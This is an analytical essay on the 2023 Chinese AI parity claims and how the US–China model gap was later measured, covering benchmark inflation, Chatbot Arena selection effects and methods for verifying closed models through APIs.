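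The profits seem to explain less of the fall than the essay does, because most of the fall came on 24 October, the day of the announcement, when the essay was also in the news. The shares had closed at 53.80 yuan just before the results came out. If a 10% fall on 24 October took them to 46.7, they had closed at about 51.9 the day before, only 3.6% below their price before the results. The announcement itself may have had little effect, because iFlytek had named the date in May and investors had had months to trade on it.

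iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, also sold shares between announcements. He sold about 40 million on 14 August for 2.35 billion yuan, or roughly 59 yuan each, the day before iFlytek released Spark 2.0. The company explained that he had to repay a loan he had taken out in 2021 to buy its shares, and that it had timed the disclosure to avoid affecting the price, according to Yicai Global's *iFlytek's Chair Pares Stake; Chinese AI Firm Releases Latest Large Language Model*. By selling before the release, Liu gave up any rise it might have caused, so the timing does not suggest that he used Spark 2.0 to get a better price.

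01.AI reached a valuation of more than $1 billion in under eight months, after a funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee Builds $1 Billion Startup in Eight Months* (2023) attributed this to the strength of its new model. However, Yicai Global and JW Insights both reported that 01.AI released the model only after completing the round. The public leaderboards therefore can't have persuaded those investors, though 01.AI may have shown them its own test results in advance. Kai-Fu Lee's reputation may have mattered as much as any score.

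Alphabet is the best example of a company whose shares rose sharply after a capability claim, but investors had more to consider than Google's claim that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4. Anyone could already try the smaller Gemini Pro, and Bloomberg reported that the release had eased wider concerns about the company's position in AI.

### Customers, officials and recruits

Chinese developers were also competing with each other. In *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector*, Osawa and Yang, who interviewed Lee, reported that local media called this "a war of 100 models". A company that said nothing could easily go unnoticed among so many rivals. Liu claimed in October that Spark 3.0 was the most capable of China's mainstream models, and in November iFLYTEK (2023) wrote that "reputable evaluations" had ranked it highly, particularly for medical, legal and educational uses.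 The many applications to join CLUE's ranking in May suggest that other developers valued rankings too.

It is unclear whether rankings brought in business. More than 75,000 companies had applied to try Ernie's API by 17 March, and more than 120,000 ten days later, when Li was describing Ernie as two months behind ChatGPT. Baidu could evidently attract customers without claiming parity. When Liu launched Spark in May, he announced that more than 3,000 businesses from 36 industries would be the first to use it, according to Li (2023). They had signed up months before the state-linked Xinhua Institute ranked Spark first in August.

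Officials and job applicants might also notice a ranking, because few of them could test the models themselves. But none of this evidence connects a ranking to a particular contract, subsidy or hire. A tender that awarded points for a model's rank would show such a connection, as would a grant decision that cited a ranking. Without such documents, it is a reasonable guess that companies hoped rankings would help them win contracts, subsidies or hires.

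### Claims under the chip controls

Li announced that Ernie equalled GPT-4 on the same day that Washington tightened its chip controls. The timing was probably a coincidence, although it made the speech look defiant. Li was speaking at a company conference, and Fortune had published its report of the speech by 5:20 a.m. Washington time. But the report mentioned that the United States was tightening the controls, so Baidu may have known that they were coming. Baidu also had a more general reason to present itself as a national success, because the Chinese government openly supported AI.

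iFlytek made a more direct claim about the controls. The United States had put the company on a trade blacklist in October 2019, so it had a particular interest in finding Chinese chips. In August 2023 Liu announced that chips from Huawei, iFlytek's partner, had matched Nvidia's A100, according to TechNode (2023). Tom's Hardware pointed out that Huawei had not confirmed such a chip. iFlytek repeated the claim on 19 October and named the chip as the Ascend 910B, as Li, in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches*, reported. Five days later it announced that it and Huawei would build a joint platform for developing AI.

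The claim holds up on paper. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, examined technical documents for both generations of the Ascend 910. The fastest first-generation version could apparently perform 320 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly comparable to the A100, and the 910B has a higher maximum.

But training depends on software, the links between chips and how many chips the factory can deliver, as well as on maximum speed. The A100 was also an easy target by then, because it had been the state of the art in 2020. iFlytek had similarly compared its Spark model with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

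### The race in American politics

American companies also had political reasons to talk about China. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 shows that Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency for AI, asked the witnesses what dangers to guard against in setting one up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that regulation might slow American industry and so let China or somebody else make faster progress. Without Welch's question, his warning sounds like an argument against regulation.

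Earlier in the same hearing, Altman had himself proposed such an agency, which would license AI work above a certain level of capability and require safety tests and independent audits. He also warned that the rules might burden small companies and open-source developers, and wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but mainly keep out smaller competitors. A licensing system could have helped OpenAI in that way, so Altman's support for regulation was not necessarily against his company's interests.

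By May 2025 he had become less keen on regulation. He told senators that he did not think the government's standards institute needed to set AI standards, though it could be helpful, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press. Tech Brew (2025) reported that at the same hearing he described America's lead over China as "not a huge amount of time". OpenAI could tell customers that it had the best model and tell senators that the lead was small without contradicting itself, but each audience was given the claim that suited the company.

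Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this use of China back several years. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In May 2023 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Department of Defense deal in 2022, described America's position as "relatively precarious".

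Transformer acknowledges that some of these people sincerely believe in the race. It also discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has paid for work at CSET and other groups in the same debate. A contract or a donor is a reason to check someone's evidence about China, whichever side they are on.

### Two or three years behind?

A few weeks after Altman's testimony, the researchers Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that the fear of China was overblown. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, they reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the country's language models "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones. In their view, new American rules would not let China take the lead.

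They argued that Chinese developers depended on copying and adjusting research from abroad, so if progress elsewhere slowed, China's probably would too. Foreign observers also tended to be impressed by the wrong things. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count.

Chips were another weakness. Among 26 large Chinese models, Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, found 17 that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Chinese companies also faced stricter rules than any under discussion in Washington. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine, and 89 recalls the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

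CSET, where Toner worked, summarised the article as a reply to people who feared that regulation would let China overtake. In his Senate committee testimony that September, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) repeated that China was behind by "years, not months". He added that a country's strength in AI also depends on how widely its businesses adopt it. By one measure of access to and use of information technology, China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places below the United States.

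The estimate of two to three years is the weakest part of the case. Toner and colleagues did not name the researchers behind it, say how many there were or explain how they reached it. Ding gave a shorter figure of his own in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published the same month. He said that Chinese models had matched GPT-3 on benchmarks about one and a half to two years after its release. That figure describes a period before ChatGPT, when Chinese companies had much less reason to hurry.

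The estimate also fits badly with the tests of 2023. If China had been two to three years behind in June, its best models would have been about level with American models from between mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out, and mid-2021. But that month Ernie 3.5 beat ChatGPT on most of the newspaper's benchmarks. By January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's release, Ernie 4.0 roughly matched GPT-4 when the Hong Kong test compared them in Chinese.

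Toner and colleagues could reply that Ernie was still behind in English and programming, and that OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 in December 2022, three months before its release. Both points imply a longer lag, but probably not one of three years.

By March 2025, few experts still believed that the United States had a long lead over China. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.* (Lim, 2025) reported that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought it "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two". City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) reported that most experts its contributor spoke to put the gap at six to nine months at most. These estimates are for 2025, and the gap could have been much wider in 2023.

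The length of the lag matters for the argument about regulation. If American rules delayed a new model by six months, they would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but all of a six-month one. The other half of the argument, that Beijing was already restricting its own companies more heavily, doesn't depend on the lag. *Regulate or Compete?*, an analysis on an online forum, also supported safety rules, concluding that America's lead and the risks of AI were both large enough to justify them even if they stifled some innovation.

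### Reasons to look weaker

The Chinese researchers behind the estimate may simply have been honest. Because they spoke anonymously, they had no product to advertise, but nobody could ask them to justify their figure. They might also have wanted more money or better chips for their field, and a large gap would help them argue for both.

iFlytek's own executives disagreed about what was holding Chinese models back. In August 2023 Liu Qingfeng said that there was "no problem with the algorithms" in China and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Pandaily's *iFLYTEK's Liu Qingfeng*. This was also when he praised Huawei's chips, so his diagnosis suited the partner whose hardware he was promoting.

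Liu Cong, the head of iFlytek's research institute, was less optimistic in November. He told Zhou (2023), in *Dialogue with iFLYTEK Liu Cong*, that a gap remained between the best Chinese and foreign models, and that algorithms were a large part of it. GPT-4, for example, could run other programs on its own while working on a difficult problem. He also listed computing power and high-quality data as obstacles, and expected catching up to be a "protracted war".

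His admission was awkward for a company that had just celebrated passing ChatGPT, which makes it more believable than a boast would have been. His answers could have helped make a case for state support, and he did mention the government's great attention to the field, but Zhou's article quotes no request for money. His chairman had also admitted a gap in October, but as part of the publicity for the next model.

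Chinese companies may also have played down their progress because they feared further controls. A Chinese company that appears to have caught up gives American officials evidence that their restrictions are too loose, as happened in 2026 after DeepSeek released its V4 model. Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought American models were still ahead, while another contributor to the same discussion wanted to close loopholes in the controls so that America could get years ahead.

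None of the executives quoted here gave this as a reason for caution, and in 2023 the best-known Chinese companies mostly announced parity. Baidu and iFlytek had customers at home to impress, and iFlytek was already on the blacklist. A strong Chinese model can also lead to looser rules in America. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said it showed that President Trump had been right to cancel the previous administration's order on AI.

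### When a claim pays

The incentive to make a claim depends partly on how likely it is to be refuted, and claims about closed models are hard to test. Suppose a claim brings a company an immediate gain of G, and a loss of L if someone later refutes it. If the probability of refutation is q, the company's expected gain is G − qL, so the claim is worth making when q is less than G/L. With G = 10 and L = 20, that threshold is one half. At q = 0.3 the company expects to gain 4, and at q = 0.7 it expects to lose 4.

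Closed access lowers q because refuting a claim requires someone to get hold of the model, run a test clear enough to settle the question, and make people notice the result. Suppose a test of a false claim has an 80% chance of being clear enough, and a clear result has a 75% chance of being noticed. If anyone can download the model, q is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and the false claim loses 2 on average. If restrictions halve the chance that a capable tester gets access, q falls to 0.3 and the same claim gains 4 on average.

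Vague wording, such as Li's "overall level" or Liu Qingfeng's unspecified "ChatGPT", also lowers q by making a clear test harder. A delay in testing helps the company too. By the time the Hong Kong team tested Ernie 4.0, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, so a refutation of the October claim would have been out of date.

Baidu's and iFlytek's shares both fell on the day of their October claims, which suggests that G is much less certain than in the model. L also varies widely. Alphabet lost nearly $100 billion in value in February 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error that anyone could look up. Google's misleading Gemini video brought it little more than embarrassing coverage.

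The model also assumes that a company that says nothing gains and loses nothing. But a company may lose by staying silent in a market with a hundred competing AI models. If it would lose 4, the claim is worth making whenever 10 − 20q is greater than −4, which raises the limit on q from 0.5 to 0.7. An understatement is worthwhile for a much smaller gain, because customers rarely complain that an AI model is better than its developer said. L is then close to zero, although the company may lose customers who believe the understatement.

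The model also does not allow for sincere error. BAAI did not know that its training data contained a whole maths test, so it had no reason to weigh the risk of someone finding out. Managers who believe a flattering internal result will think q is low and announce the result in good faith.

Expecting to make more announcements can give a company a reason to be honest even when its claims are hard to test. Suppose the company expects to make four more, each worth 10, and one refutation would halve the value of all of them. That adds 20 to the loss, so L becomes 40 and the claim is worthwhile only if q is below a quarter. A start-up that may run out of money within a year has less reason than Baidu or Google to worry about later announcements.

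## How far behind Chinese models were, measured afterwards

In June 2023, Toner and colleagues estimated that China was two or three years behind, relying on unnamed researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later used test scores and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Its analysis covers models released up to December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

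### From scores to months

Epoch AI starts from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 40 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method also used to score school exams, which assumes that each model has a single underlying capability and that its expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. The expected score is near zero when the questions are far too hard for the model, near 100% when they are far too easy, and rises fastest in between. Fitting all the curves together lets Epoch compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

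Epoch AI calculates the lag from scores. It takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher. The lag is the time since that date. Scores within one point of each other, which matter most for 2023, count as equal.

| Model | Released | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 116.62 | 105.78–121.73 |
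| GPT-4, first version (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.76 | 118.56–130.42 |
| GPT-4, June version (OpenAI) | June 2023 | 121.73 | 113.01–125.19 |
| Qwen-14B (Alibaba) | September 2023 | 111.82 | 99.59–117.97 |
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | November 2023 | 117.26 | 108.22–122.34 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | May 2024 | 125.54 | 118.21–128.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 129.26 | 122.12–131.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 136.51 | 132.41–138.30 |

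On 6 May 2024, Yi-34B was still the best Chinese model with a score. The first American model better than it was GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, so the lag was almost 14 months. DeepSeek-V2 came out on 7 May 2024 and counted as equal to GPT-4. The lag then fell because it was now measured from the release of the first American model better than GPT-4.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Yi-34B was less than eight months behind GPT-4 when 01.AI released it. Six months later it was almost 14 months behind, although neither model had changed. Chinese models released in between could shorten the lag only if they came within a point of GPT-4.

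The scores also start in January 2023, so the method could not have detected a two-year lag in June of that year. But if Chinese developers needed 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, they were much less than two or three years behind on that occasion.

### How firm the 14 months are

Epoch AI describes a Chinese model as surpassing GPT-4 in May 2024, but that model, DeepSeek-V2, scored 0.22 points less than GPT-4 and counted as level only under the one-point rule. Without that rule, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 was Qwen2.5-72B, 18 months after GPT-4's release. The lag also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. The June version scored four points less than the March version, and DeepSeek-V2 easily beat it 11 months after the June version's release.

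The interval around GPT-4's March score is almost 12 points wide, more than the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If GPT-4's true score is at the top of the interval, 130.42, and every other score is right, the first Chinese model to come within a point of it is DeepSeek-V3, 21 months after GPT-4. If the true score is at the bottom, 118.56, Yi-34B misses that one-point margin by only 0.3 points. A slightly higher score for Yi-34B, well inside its own interval, would then put the catch-up in November 2023, less than eight months after GPT-4.

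The evidence is therefore consistent with a lag of about eight to 21 months, though the extremes are unlikely. Varying one score while holding the others fixed also exaggerates the uncertainty, because an error in judging a benchmark's difficulty tends to shift several models' scores together. When Epoch AI recalculated the index in 2026, GPT-4's March score barely changed, to 125.96, but its interval rose to 121.50–133.96, which makes the early date less plausible.

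Missing scores are another weakness. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model from November 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B from February 2024 without index scores. If either had scored within a point of GPT-4, the catch-up date would be earlier.

### Ernie and Spark are not in the data

The May 2024 date does not refute Baidu's announcement of parity seven months earlier, because Epoch AI's data contain no version of Ernie. They also contain no version of iFlytek's Spark (the "Muse Spark" in the 2026 list is a Meta model). Every Chinese model from 2023 that has a score is an open-weights model, and the best of them, Yi-34B, came from a company that did not claim to have matched GPT-4.

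The index therefore neither confirms nor refutes Baidu's claim. Omitting a Chinese model can only make the measured lag too long, because the calculation uses the best Chinese model on each day. If Ernie 4.0 had been scored and had come within a point of GPT-4, the catch-up date would have been October 2023, and Epoch AI's rule would have given a lag of zero because GPT-4 was still the leading American model.

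Ernie would probably have fallen short. The Hong Kong team's English test placed it slightly above Anthropic's Claude 2, which scores 119.06 on Epoch AI's index, and below GPT-4. A similar position on the index would put Ernie a little ahead of Yi-34B and leave the May 2024 date unchanged. This is a guess from one test. The narrower claim that Ernie equalled GPT-4 in Chinese can't be tested with an index that combines all results into one number.

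iFlytek's October claim had an easier target, GPT-3.5. Yi-34B reached that level on the index nine days after iFlytek's announcement. At least one Chinese company could therefore build a model that good at the time, which makes the claim plausible without showing that Spark had done it.

### Whether Chinese developers exaggerated more

Many published scores come from the developers themselves. If Chinese companies inflated theirs more than American ones did, comparisons based on those scores would understate the gap. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, looked for such a difference. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, collected 194 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark.

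The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they overstated their scores (p = 0.29). Elsewhere on the project's website, Donahue gives the p-value as 0.13, which is also above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of equality. The interval around the 5.0 implies that the discrepancies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If half the pairs came from each country, the margin of error on the difference between the countries' averages would be about three points. The study would probably not detect it if Chinese developers were overstating their scores by six points and American developers by four, or the other way round.

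To show that the two groups were practically equal, Donahue would have to choose a difference too small to matter, such as one point, and check that the whole interval lay within that distance of zero. With discrepancies this variable, that would take roughly 1,800 pairs, even if the two averages were identical.

The comparison also doesn't detect inflation from leaked test questions, which raise the scores developers report as well as those outsiders measure. SPAR's *How We Built This* acknowledges this and adds that only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides to compare.

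Epoch AI found much less exaggeration when it ran GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, on one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. Alibaba had reported 71.1% for Qwen 3, and Epoch AI measured 70.7%. Across the eight models, the published scores were about 0.7 points higher on average, with a margin of error of about two points. That rules out a five-point exaggeration for these leading models on this test, but developers may be less careful with other tests or smaller models.

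Neither study reveals much about 2023. SPAR doesn't count its pairs by year and describes its data as a snapshot of the models of March 2026, so very few pairs may date from 2023, the year of the parity claims. The outside checks from that year had mixed results. Martínez confirmed GPT-4's multiple-choice bar exam score, but Gemini Pro fell well short of the MMLU score Google reported.

### How the measure changes the answer

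Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of its yearly survey, also compares the two countries. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the report showed the gap had collapsed to 2.7%. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the user ranking on Chatbot Arena with a rating of 1,503. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464.

On the Elo scale, a lead of 39 points means that users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The lead is also 2.7% of 1,464, but that percentage isn't a meaningful measure of the gap, because the zero point of Arena ratings is arbitrary. If the organisers added 1,000 to every rating, the votes would not change, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

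Rogelberg (2026) rates GPT-4 above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000 for May 2023, which means users would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. The gap has narrowed a great deal since then by this measure. But Ernie was still in a restricted trial that May, and the Chinese rating probably belongs to a small open-weights model, so the comparison may overstate how far behind China's best developers were.

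The Next Web also mentions gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, which it dates to May 2023. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) gives the smallest of these, 17.5 points, as the gap on MMLU. By November, Yi-34B was about ten points below the MMLU score that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. The 2023 gap on a single benchmark could thus vary widely depending on the month and on which models the survey included.

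Another problem with percentage scores is that they cannot go above 100. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that on any measure with a ceiling, the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, even if one increases its computing power much faster than the other. They assume only that the score never falls as computing power increases and that it changes smoothly.

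If benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, the gap between two models' scores can shrink while the gap in their capability stays the same. For example, if one model is always one unit ahead of another on a standard logistic curve, it scores 73% when the weaker model scores 50%, a gap of 23 points. After both improve by three units, they score 98% and 95%, a gap of three points.

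Whether the shrinkage matters depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants it to make fewer mistakes in that time, so the difference between a good model and a slightly better one eventually stops mattering. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and may keep noticing the difference because task length has no upper limit.

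Some of the published estimates in the table compare open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. The two gaps are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed.

| Measure | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2023–2025 | China and US | 7 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, February 2026 | China and US | about 6.8% |
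| Epoch Capabilities Index, February 2026 | China and US | 3–5% |
| SPAR's index of outside tests, February 2026 | China and US | about 1.4% |
| Benchmarks with private questions | open and closed | 8–10 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | open and closed | 4–6 months |

The three percentages come from Donahue, who attributes the smallest one to removing developers' inflated scores. That explanation is doubtful because developers in both countries were found to inflate their scores about equally, so removing the inflation would leave the gap much the same. Differences in the scales and in the choice of tests are a more likely cause.

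The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. Open models were further behind on private tests, whose questions their developers could not have seen. Leaked or rehearsed questions on the public tests could explain the difference, but the private tests may simply cover harder skills. Whether the gap appears to grow or shrink also depends on the measure. The same analysis found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, found its widest gap, almost ten months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3.

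### The position in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weights model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because time passed. The best American open-weights model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

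Raschka counts the lag from the day a closed model first reached a given score, while Epoch AI counts it from the last day the leading American model scored no higher. A Chinese model that exactly matched GPT-4 in October 2023 would therefore have been seven months behind by Raschka's rule and level by Epoch AI's.

Other estimates for 2026 are mostly similar. Epoch AI found that open models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January, compared with three months in its earlier analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models could complete. An American government test of DeepSeek V4 found a lag of eight months, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied two, according to Live in the Future. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that the best American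 systems were still ahead.

All these figures depend on which models the public can use. Raschka leaves out closed Chinese models, one of which might be ahead of Kimi, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

None of this is evidence about the claims of 2023. The lag has gone up and down since then, so extending a trend backwards won't give its earlier value. A lag of three months today would be equally possible whether Baidu had been level with OpenAI in 2023 or two years behind. The tests have also changed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares open and closed models using different benchmarks for 2022–2024 than for later years, and Raschka's series begins only in May 2024.

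Baidu's claim was also about one model, Ernie 4.0. Kimi's success in 2026 doesn't change how good that model was, and neither would a poor result for a later Ernie. To measure Ernie 4.0 now, a tester would need the version Li demonstrated in October 2023. The closest substitute is the Hong Kong team's test three months later.

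## How a closed model can be tested from another country

The Hong Kong team compared Ernie 4.0 with GPT-4 through their APIs, without access to either model's weights. Most foreign tests of a closed model work this way, so the tester has to trust that the company answered with the model it was selling. Secret questions, user votes, government testers and cryptography can all reduce this reliance on the company, but they usually require trusting someone else.

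### Asking questions through an API

A tester can learn which of two rival services gave better answers in a given week by asking both the same new questions several times that week. The result may not last, because a service can change, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Careful testers therefore ask for a dated snapshot of the model and repeat some questions at the end to catch any change made during the test.

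The answers may also come from more than one model. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for the Chinese company Moonshot AI's K3 model, reports that when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused a request in the coding tool Claude Code, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A score published for Fable 5 can therefore include answers from Opus 4.8. A tester might not notice a similar substitution if nobody disclosed it. A hidden search tool is easier to detect, because a model without one cannot answer questions about that morning's news.

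The language of the questions also affects the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, asked Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. CAISI found that in Chinese the answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with only 7% in English. A foreigner who tested only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

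A company could also quietly use a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect this. Tests that looked only at the text of the answers often missed subtle substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the same model or a cheaper model that handled only some requests. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token worked better, but many APIs don't provide them.

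Partial substitution is hard to catch because it lowers the score only slightly. Suppose a company advertises a model that scores 80% on a test but secretly uses a cheaper one that scores 70%. A tester who knows the 80% figure is right needs about 140 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the company sends only one request in five to the cheaper model, the score falls to 78%, and the tester needs about 3,200 questions.

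Testers can get a reliable reference score for an open-weights model by running it themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the published weights, and found detectable differences for 11 of the services. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes similar differences between companies offering OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b.

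These differences may be unintentional. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that providers compress weights to save money and sometimes introduce bugs. The company now scores each provider against its own copy of the official weights, and a score of 100% means a match. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* adds that default settings and limits on answer length can also change the results.

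Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a closed model. An outsider can show that the service has changed since last month, but can't show that it ever ran the model described in the press release.

### Secret questions

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but readers must then trust whoever holds the questions to have written a fair test, marked it consistently and kept it from every competing developer.

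That trust can easily suffer, as it did with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. The next month Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had verbally agreed that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether it had done so.

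As with CLEVA, testing a model through its API also shows the developer the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its sets of reasoning puzzles "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

A tester can reduce how much others have to trust them by publishing a hash of the question file before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. When the tester later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they are the original ones. This rules out swapping questions after seeing the scores, but not an earlier leak. Because the released questions are public, the tester has to write a new set for the next test.

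### User votes

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions. Visitors ask whatever they like, then choose between answers from two unnamed models. The site fits ratings to these votes so that a model rated A should beat a model rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

The formula also allows comparisons between models that were never paired in a vote. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C by the same margin, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. This assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so it works badly if, say, programmers prefer A and poets prefer C.

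An Arena rating measures which answers visitors prefer, and they may prefer a long or friendly answer to a correct one. Developers can also tailor their models to these preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. Large companies could test many versions and publish only the best result.

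Submitting many models and keeping only the highest rating would raise a company's rating even if its models hadn't improved. Suppose it submits 27 identical models, and each rating has a standard error of ten points. The highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were only 22 points apart, according to Stanford HAI, so a 20-point error could lift the fourth company almost to first place.

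Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helped, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model's win rate on an Arena-style test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The site, then called LMArena, replied that any developer could submit models for private testing and that it had described the practice publicly. It objected that the 112% gain came from an automated benchmark, not users' votes. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public could not try them. That last point is reasonable, but the site could still have published how many versions each company had tested. The critics had an interest too, since several worked for Cohere, which makes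 its own models.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 provided clearer evidence of a problem. The company advertised second place on the site, which it had won with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd.

### Government testers

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. The testers ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

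Because the weights were public, CAISI needed neither DeepSeek's permission nor its help. It has since used the same approach for several other models.

| Chinese model | Results published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | best Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
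| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | about eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) | July 2026 | about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | well behind the best American models in cyber skills, the only area tested |

The V4 evaluation is the most useful for judging a developer's claims, because it found a lag of eight months, while DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks implied two. DeepSeek's figures put V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to the older GPT-5. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to suit the result. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly.

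| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 95% |
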